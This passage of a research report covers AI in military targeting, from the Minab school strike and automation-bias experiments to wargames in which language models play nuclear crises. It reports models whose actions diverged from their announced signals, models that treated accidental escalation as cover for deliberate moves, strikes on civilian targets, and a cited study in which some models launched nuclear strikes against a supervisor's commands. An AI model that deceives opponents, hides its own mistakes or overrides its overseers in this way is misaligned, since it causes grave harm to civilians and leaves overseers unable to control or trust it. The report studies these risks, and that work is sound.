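No public evidence shows that an AI system found the school or decided to attack it. The wrong classification was already in the database when staff loaded the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets. The site was then among the targets recommended for the first day. Published accounts do not establish whether software or a person ranked it so high, or whether a language model was involved.

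Bloomberg's sources nevertheless said that overreliance on AI contributed. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This would be a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that there is no problem, even if the software has not checked for one.

Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials and others who spoke to the news site Semafor blamed human mistakes rather than AI, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*. But software can work as intended and still contribute to an error if its users misunderstand what it checks.

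CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings about old data, while Bloomberg's said staff expected Maven to provide such warnings. This discrepancy remains unexplained. Perhaps the databases displayed the warnings but Maven did not, or senior officers saw them but their staff did not. The explanation would determine whether to fix the software or the rules for approving targets.

### Would better fusion have prevented the strike?

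The case for better fusion seems strong at first because the necessary information existed, although the analyst's remark was in an unconnected tool. A program that compared each target with recent images and public maps could have found the conflict. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

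More data feeds alone would not have been enough. If several displays all take a building's identity from the same database entry, treating their agreement as confirmation is another case of double counting. The software also has to show evidence that contradicts the entry, and somebody has to act on that evidence. At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they had.

Those warnings may have been too general, however. Suppose 500 of 1,000 targets carry a warning about old data and one of the 500 is a school. Finding it could mean checking all 500, and a hurried commander will be tempted to ignore the warning. If the software instead marks five targets as possible schools and one of them is a school, checking all five takes little time. Better fusion would probably have made the error easier to catch, provided it produced a specific warning and the rules stopped the strike until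 someone had responded to it.

### Did speed remove the time to check?

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising the first day's thousand or so targets. Preparing a target list once took staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Staff who spend hours on a list have more chances to notice that a building looks wrong, although nobody has shown that they would have noticed this one.

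But the error had gone uncorrected for years before anyone was in a hurry. The school was a fixed site, so only the war plan imposed a deadline. If checking a target against a recent image and a public map takes ten minutes, 21 analysts could check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day. Correcting all the underlying records takes much more work. When the Pentagon began updating several thousand outdated North Korean targets in 2017, updating the critical information alone took more than a year.

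An earlier case, from before Maven existed, shows that slow targeting can fail in the same way. On 7 May 1999, in the seventh week of NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. They were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had located the target by an unsound method and that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. An intelligence officer doubted the target but failed to stop the strike.

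This kind of error can therefore happen in a slow process too, but speed probably made the strike in Minab more likely. The process had become fast enough to produce a very long target list without anyone looking closely at each site. The software had also saved hours of clerical work, which commanders could have chosen to use for a last check of fixed targets near civilians.

### Shared patterns and missing error rates

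In most of these cases, a display did not show where its information came from or how old it was. Commanders saw missiles without being told that the data came from a test, and saw a building's classification without the analyst's doubts about it. Independent evidence helped when someone looked for it outside the faulty part of the system, as NORAD's officers did when they contacted the sensor stations. In Minab, independent evidence was available for years, but no one used it to correct the record.

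People stopped some errors and caused others. Petrov was right to distrust his system, while the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust theirs. Neither always overriding the machine nor never overriding it would have worked in both cases. Repairs also tended to address only the most recent fault, so the new test centre did not protect against the faulty chip.

Like any set of investigated failures, these cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Commanders may have bypassed the same warnings for hundreds of other Iranian targets that were military, or for other mistaken targets that nobody has investigated. One known school among more than 1,000 targets therefore does not mean the error rate was one in 1,000.

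Even complete counts can give very different rates, depending on the denominator. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on one flight was about one in 20,000. How far a crew could trust a decision to fire depends instead on the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft. That share was two of 11, or 18 percent, if Patriot's only other engagements were the nine against ballistic missiles.

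American missile warning records are unusual because they include false alarms. In an October 1980 Senate report, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 times in 18 months that officers conferred over a possible threat, in addition to some 3,700 routine conferences. Investigators could get a comparable figure for targeting by checking a random sample of approved targets, including those that caused no complaint, against images from the day of the strike.

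## Experiments with people who supervise or face military AI

Rules on military AI mostly rely on people to catch the machine's errors. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), the main American rule for weapons, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, pointed out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government left it undefined deliberately, explaining in a 2018 white paper that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Some flexibility is sensible, because a crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to decide, while a commander hunting a parked truck may have an hour. But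 because the directive sets no minimum, nobody has grounds to object that a review was too short.

The directive also requires controls that show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new approval.

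The exemptions are broad, however. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as the munition in the launcher case, do not need this senior review. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attacks are also exempt, and this category would probably include Patriot. The directive covers only weapons, so software that just recommends targets appears to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

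### The 2026 revision and the UN talks

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

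According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not provide them.

International rules are less advanced. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that, before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but not on whether it would be binding. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), three campaign groups said they wanted the conference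 to order one year of treaty negotiations.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other states for formal negotiations failed. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier.

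Even a binding rule on human control would work only if people could exercise that control. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Researchers have tested human control by giving people advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often they follow it.

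### Nine thousand people and an aeroplane

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment of this kind. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several American allies. Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

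After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each, with some or all of its distinguishing features obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the survey described it as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

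Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but this understates how persuasive the advice was. There were only two possible answers and the advice was wrong about half the time, so it should have contradicted participants in about half the rounds. If they changed their answers only when contradicted, they did so in about 46 percent of the rounds in which the advice contradicted them.

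Horowitz and Kahn studied who defers to AI. They measured each person's familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it, and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
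| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with no background in AI were somewhat wary of it, those with a little followed it most, and those with the most followed it least. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners. The right-hand column is the least certain because few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

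Because half the advice was right, whether people changed their answers in the right direction is a better measure than whether they changed them at all. Among participants who had done poorly during practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. Background therefore seemed to help this group tell good advice from bad. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who already know about it may differ in other ways.

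Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong later changed their answers more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7 points, but had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general.

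Some of this was ordinary deference to advice. People followed a well-tested human analyst more often than a well-tested AI. They preferred the AI only when both advisers were still being tested.

The participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. A trained air defence officer would have more knowledge with which to question a bad recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are a fair substitute because junior personnel do this sort of identification. That is plausible when the task is a first glance at a picture, but less so when officers have practised with one system for months and know its faults.

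### Trained people and higher stakes

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the decision feel serious. Participants saw ambiguous images from above, judged whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their judgement, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The killing was only simulated, but the more serious setting evidently did not stop people from following bad advice.

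Experts are better at resisting wrong AI advice in some tasks. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7 percent of cases wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. Reading a tissue sample is similar in some ways to searching a satellite image for a launcher, but in the military task an adversary may be trying to deceive the analyst.

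Professional pilots have made both kinds of automation error, missing problems that the machine failed to flag and acting on its false alarms. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, some pilots later remembered confirming signals that had never appeared. A commander who asks an officer what else supported a recommendation may therefore get a sincere but false answer. The system's log of what was on the screen would be better evidence.

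Much less experimental evidence exists on serving officers. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the American army and navy war colleges and published results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. Some would support adopting an AI system that they did not fully trust. The officers tended to trust systems more if the systems had a non-lethal purpose, were precise and remained under human oversight. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who expresses distrust in a questionnaire may still approve a system's recommendation during a night shift.

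### Too much trust and too little

The same person can both overtrust a system, by accepting its wrong advice, and undertrust it, by rejecting its correct advice. In a 2015 series of experiments on forecasting, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed the human forecaster.

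A long run of correct advice has the opposite effect, because checking seems pointless when it rarely finds an error. In a 1999 laboratory flying task, Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some students a reliable but imperfect monitoring aid. When the aid missed an event, those students responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had the same instruments but no aid. At Minab, some staff reportedly relied on the software in much the same way, expecting it to warn them about old intelligence.

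Rare errors are also harder to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for objects such as tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Most experiments on automation bias use advice that is wrong often enough for researchers to collect data quickly. A targeting system used in the field would presumably be wrong less often, so its users might miss a larger share of its errors than participants in those experiments did.

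### Seventy-two seconds

To meet the US Army's goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, 20 reviewers would each have to handle 50 recommendations an hour, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The times below are guesses at how long a practised reviewer would take.

| Check | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Read the recommendation and its reasons | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Look at the main image | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
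| Read the dates of the image and the target record | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Look for no-strike zones and friendly troops on the map | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Enter a decision | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Compare the site with another recent image and a public map | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Ask the analyst who identified the target | 5 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Order and examine a new satellite image | An hour or more | Over an hour |

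The first five steps fit. They can catch an obvious tractor labeled as a tank, a target inside a marked no-strike zone or a record dated 2013. They take far longer than the seven or ten seconds that participants had in the aircraft experiment. But all five use information the system has already selected, so a wrong record like the one at Minab could pass them all.

The later steps, which bring in independent evidence, do not fit in the time available. The army would need about 167 reviewers to give every recommendation just the ten-minute comparison. Its 20 reviewers could check 120 recommendations an hour this way.

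A compromise is to check only doubtful cases thoroughly. If each reviewer spends ten minutes on each of four of the 50 recommendations, 20 minutes remain for the other 46, or about 26 seconds each. That could be a good use of time if the software reliably marks the doubtful cases. But if it gives a wrong recommendation a high confidence rating, that recommendation will get only 26 seconds of review.

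An army could also set a longer minimum time for fixed buildings without delaying its response to an incoming missile. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would allow this distinction but does not require it.

### Which remedies work?

Training helps with some errors. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues taught students about automation bias before a simulated flight. The training reduced how often they followed a wrong instruction from the machine, but not how often they overlooked a problem it had missed. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic cases when a language model gave them sound advice, and 73.3 percent when some of the advice was wrong. Trained doctors were therefore still vulnerable to bad advice, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show how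 much the training helped.

Experiments on showing people the machine's **uncertainty** have had mixed results. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave pilots in a simulator a decision aid for in-flight icing. Pilots who saw its confidence change over time had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more likely to reverse a decision that was not working. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI that predicted incomes, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. This may be because people can improve on an unsure machine's answer only if they have knowledge it lacks. The displayed figure must also be correct, and the 0.87 in the launcher case may come from counting one video twice.

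**Forced delays** and similar interruptions can reduce overtrust. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to give their own answer first. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but people liked the designs less, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. A 30-second wait would also take up over 40 percent of a 72-second review.

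In both the aircraft and robot experiments, giving an answer first did not stop many participants from abandoning correct answers.

Adding a **second reviewer** did not help in the 2000 experiment, where two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. The two people shared a task and a set of displays, so their errors were not independent, which also matters when combining sensors. If each of two reviewers misses half of the bad recommendations and their errors are independent, a quarter will get past both, but half will still get through if both rely on the same misleading record.

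An army could make the second review independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict and requiring the second reviewer to use a different source of information. Nobody appears to have published a test of this with military targeting staff. Reviewing everything twice would also leave a staff of 20 only 36 seconds per review.

Armies could also copy a method from airport security. Airport scanners occasionally insert the image of a fictitious weapon into the scan of a real bag to keep screeners alert and to measure how many weapons they miss. Commanders could similarly insert known bad recommendations into exercises and measure how often reviewers fail to catch them. No current targeting programme appears to publish such an error rate.

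### When the other side uses machines

People also have to decide how to respond to an opponent's machines, or to the loss of their own. Losing a drone leaves no pilot to avenge or rescue, which could make restraint easier. Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) by running several versions of the same crisis with national security professionals, varying whether the opponent shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players who lost a drone responded with less force. Because only that detail changed between versions, this is much better evidence than a single game.

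The players' behavior matches a real case from June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone over the Gulf region. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then cancelled it. He said the expected Iranian deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft, and that it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. This is one leader's explanation of his own decision, so it isn't proof.

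Retaliating less often after drone losses does not guarantee fewer clashes, because leaders may send drones on missions too dangerous for a crew. In an invented example, a state flies ten crewed missions with a 5 percent chance of loss on each and retaliates after 60 percent of losses, so the expected number of retaliatory strikes is 0.3. If it instead flies 40 drone missions at the same risk and retaliates after only 20 percent of losses, the expected number rises to 0.4. The wargames support a lower rate of retaliation for drones, but they do not show how many more missions a government would fly over several years.

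Lin-Greenberg's drones also had remote pilots. A wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, instead included systems that could act by themselves. The game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), was set in a future where the United States, China and others use many such systems. Some players switched their systems to autonomous operation to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation.

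The RAND team also thought that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, partly because sending people shows a greater commitment. This is consistent with Lin-Greenberg's finding, since an opponent that expects little retaliation for destroying a drone may be more willing to destroy one. RAND's evidence is weaker, however, because it comes from a single game that was not repeated with people controlling everything. The game shows how such an accident could happen, but not how likely it is.

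Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) studied an extreme way to signal resolve, threatening to hand nuclear launch to a machine. They gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and made a nuclear threat. In some versions, the threat relied on an automated launch system. Automation could make the threat seem more credible and people more willing to back down, because a leader who has given up control cannot lose his nerve.

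That result gives a reckless leader a reason to automate nuclear launches. The threat can end a confrontation without a nuclear strike if the target backs down, but if it does not, or if a sensor wrongly reports that the target has attacked, the leader may be unable to stop the launch.

Members of parliament are a better sample than ordinary adults because some of them may one day sit in a cabinet during a crisis. They still answered alone, from a short text, with no intelligence briefing, allies to consult or voters to face, and their choice whether to concede Estonia had no real consequences. Wargame players argue with colleagues and live with the results of their earlier moves, but they know the game will end within hours, which may make them bolder than a real government would be. The difference in escalation between two versions of a scenario is therefore more trustworthy than the share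 of players who escalate in either one.

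## Simulated crises played by language models

Simulated crises played by language models cost much less to repeat than wargames with human experts. The same kind of model might also write the one-page summary for the head of government in the launcher case, or list her options.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises do not cover advice from AI. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project in which language models are meant to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. If such a model is biased towards escalation, the list of options it gives a leader may still look ordinary.

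### How a simulated crisis works

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential simulation design in 2024. Eight copies of one language model each played a country with its own history and goals. Every simulated day, each copy picked actions from a list of 27. Another model described the consequences, and the copies received its summary before choosing again. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

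Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played this 14-day game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of the game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained with human feedback to give answers people prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions outnumbered escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear steps were rare.

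Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and national security experts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be. The comparison with people is valuable because the newer experiments have no human players and can only rank models against one another.

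### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, built a more detailed game between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model also read a description of the leader it was playing. Alpha's leader was cautious, while Beta's was unpredictable and willing to take risks.

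On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, which announced what it intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Neither player saw the other's choices until both had chosen.

The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the steps but not their numerical values. The side that took the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two steps, and a lead of five points won the game.

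The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Highest level reached was at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it only once. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear options, and random accidents built into the game escalated them to strategic war. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these two cases as choices, but his main text attributes both to accidents. Claude never went that far in its 14 games, which is weak evidence that it never would. A model with a 19 percent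 chance of choosing strategic war in each game would avoid it in all 14 about one time in 20.

The figures for tactical nuclear use are probably somewhat too high. Payne's ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above a nuclear strike on a military target, so a model that only made the threat appears to count as having used nuclear weapons. He reports tactical use in 95 percent of games, or 20 of 21. He also seems to say that players made such threats before any nuclear use three times, so at least 17 games probably included a real nuclear strike. The rates for individual models may be too high by more, because a model that answered a nuclear strike with only a threat would also count as having used nuclear weapons.

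The models often did not act as they had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals half the time. Claude's matched 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of the 285 conditional threats.

### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win.

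GPT-5.2 lost all four games against its rivals when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. It reached the level counted as tactical nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline and in one of its six open-ended games, which include those it played against itself. In one game with a deadline, a race for mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn. Its reasoning included the statement that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it carried out a limited nuclear strike and won.

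Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one, but it failed to anticipate a change in its opponent's behaviour. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, it led by 3.98 points and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won outright. A strategic adviser could make the same error by assuming that a government will keep holding back because it has done so for weeks.

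The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, they faced a threat to their regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. He mentions that in early rounds without enforced deadlines, GPT-5.2 held back even when told that it had to strike first to survive. This supports his explanation, but he gives no figures. Running every scenario with and without a deadline would separate the two effects.

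### Accidents and concessions

Any action at or above nuclear signalling carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which moved the action up by one to three steps. At 10 percent, a game with 20 such actions would have an 88 percent chance of at least one accident. In practice, accidents happened in 86 percent of games.

Only the player who suffered the accident knew that the escalation was unintended. That player could say so in a public statement, but several passages Payne quotes show models looking for an advantage instead. GPT-5.2 wrote that an accident gave it "a 'madman' window", because its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Gemini planned to use the same impression to secure its gains. Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move. These examples suggest that a government should not count on its software to recommend admitting a mistake, although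 they do not show how often models behaved this way.

In one of the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident escalated that order by three steps to an attack on cities. GPT-5.2 had shown real restraint, but it had already escalated so far that one malfunction was enough to cause a catastrophe.

The ladder included eight ways to make concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model used any of them. The models sometimes reduced the violence, even when losing. The most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7 percent of decisions.

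The opponent also affected how far a crisis escalated. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini played the same scenario for 16 turns and reached a threat of strategic nuclear strikes. With only one game for each pairing, chance could explain some of this difference. But a government that tests only its own model will not learn how that model behaves against another country's.

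### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues tested models on a broad set of scenarios and checked their answers for consistency, instead of running long games. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the team inserted different countries and extra sentences to create 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, which helps build Thunderforge and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The team published its scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the work.

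Half of the scenarios, 76, concerned escalation. The models had to choose between recommending no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

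These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted games and Jensen's team counted single answers. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, which is roughly the average length of Payne's games. That is still well below the 64 to 86 percent he found. The deadlines, scoring and escalating opponents in his games probably explain much of the remaining gap.

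The benchmark's most important result for military users may be how often a model changed its answer.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
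| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The overall agreement of 43 percent overstates the inconsistency. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row on only 44 percent of prompts. Some disagreements were also small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it. The 24 percent of prompts with mixed answers are more worrying. Two officers could ask the same model the same question, and only one might be advised to make a nuclear threat. An officer who asked several times would at least see that the advice is unstable.

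Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation, but it was not always cautious. It recommended no escalation in 58 percent of answers, more often than any other model, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often.

A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a weak predictor of its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. All eight almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to seek them.

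### Countries and framing

The scenarios left the acting country blank, and the team filled in different countries. When the models advised North Korea, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers. The figure was 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine countries. Earlier tests of models in nuclear scenarios used invented countries, so they could not detect the effect of a real country's identity.

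Some of the difference may be reasonable. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the differences bias. The differences could still mislead officers who use a model to play an adversary in a wargame, because they cannot easily tell whether the model's choices reflect the country's doctrine or its reputation in the training data.

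Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and another mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models' answers did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers shifted significantly. A worried official could easily include such sentences in a prompt without meaning to influence the answer.

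### Strikes on civilian targets

Drinkall adapted Rivera's design to measure legal and moral risk. Six invented countries, all played by the same model, fought an air conflict over 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five kinds of strike on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as railway stations, and five on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Attacking a purely civilian target violates the principle of distinction in the law of war.

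GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games. At least one country attacked a civilian target in 17 percent of Gemini's games, about a third of GPT-4o's and 67 percent of Llama's. Llama ordered an average of 3.5 such attacks per game and Gemini 0.9.

Each game allowed up to 252 actions, and even Llama chose civilian targets only about 1.4 percent of the time. Random choice would have produced 42 civilian strikes per game. The models had evidently learned to avoid these targets, but not reliably enough to comply with a legal prohibition. Drinkall points out that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression.

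The harm grew as the games continued. Drinkall assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each kind of target, based on recent wars. For strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, the average rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough because each is based on only three historical attacks, but the trend was upward for all three models and would not be visible in a test that ends after one answer.

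### Reducing escalation through settings and prompts

Elbaum and Panter tried two easy remedies in Rivera's game. One was to add fewer than 50 words to the prompt. The other was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature of T raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Three options with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of about 78, 20 and 2 percent at 0.5.

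| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | n/a |
| Add advice from research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

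Asking for thoughts on de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. Without this prompt, there had been about six attacks in ten games. The countries still escalated during the game, but less. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careless use makes the models look worse than they need to be. But they tested one small model, Mistral-7B, in one scenario, with ten games per setting. They expected the model's limited safety training to make it a hard test, which is plausible. Still, the same prompt might not restrain GPT-5.2 on the last turn before a deadline, and Payne leaves such tests to future work.

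Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often. This reduces escalation when escalation is an unlikely choice, but makes nuclear threats more common when a threat is the most probable answer. A lower temperature would presumably also make a model's answers more consistent, but not better, in the benchmark, which Jensen and colleagues ran at a temperature of 1.

The game also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always gave in would score well on escalation, but few governments would find its advice useful. Users also cannot assume that models will follow instructions. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and models with stronger reasoning were not safer.

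### How well do simulated crises predict real advice?

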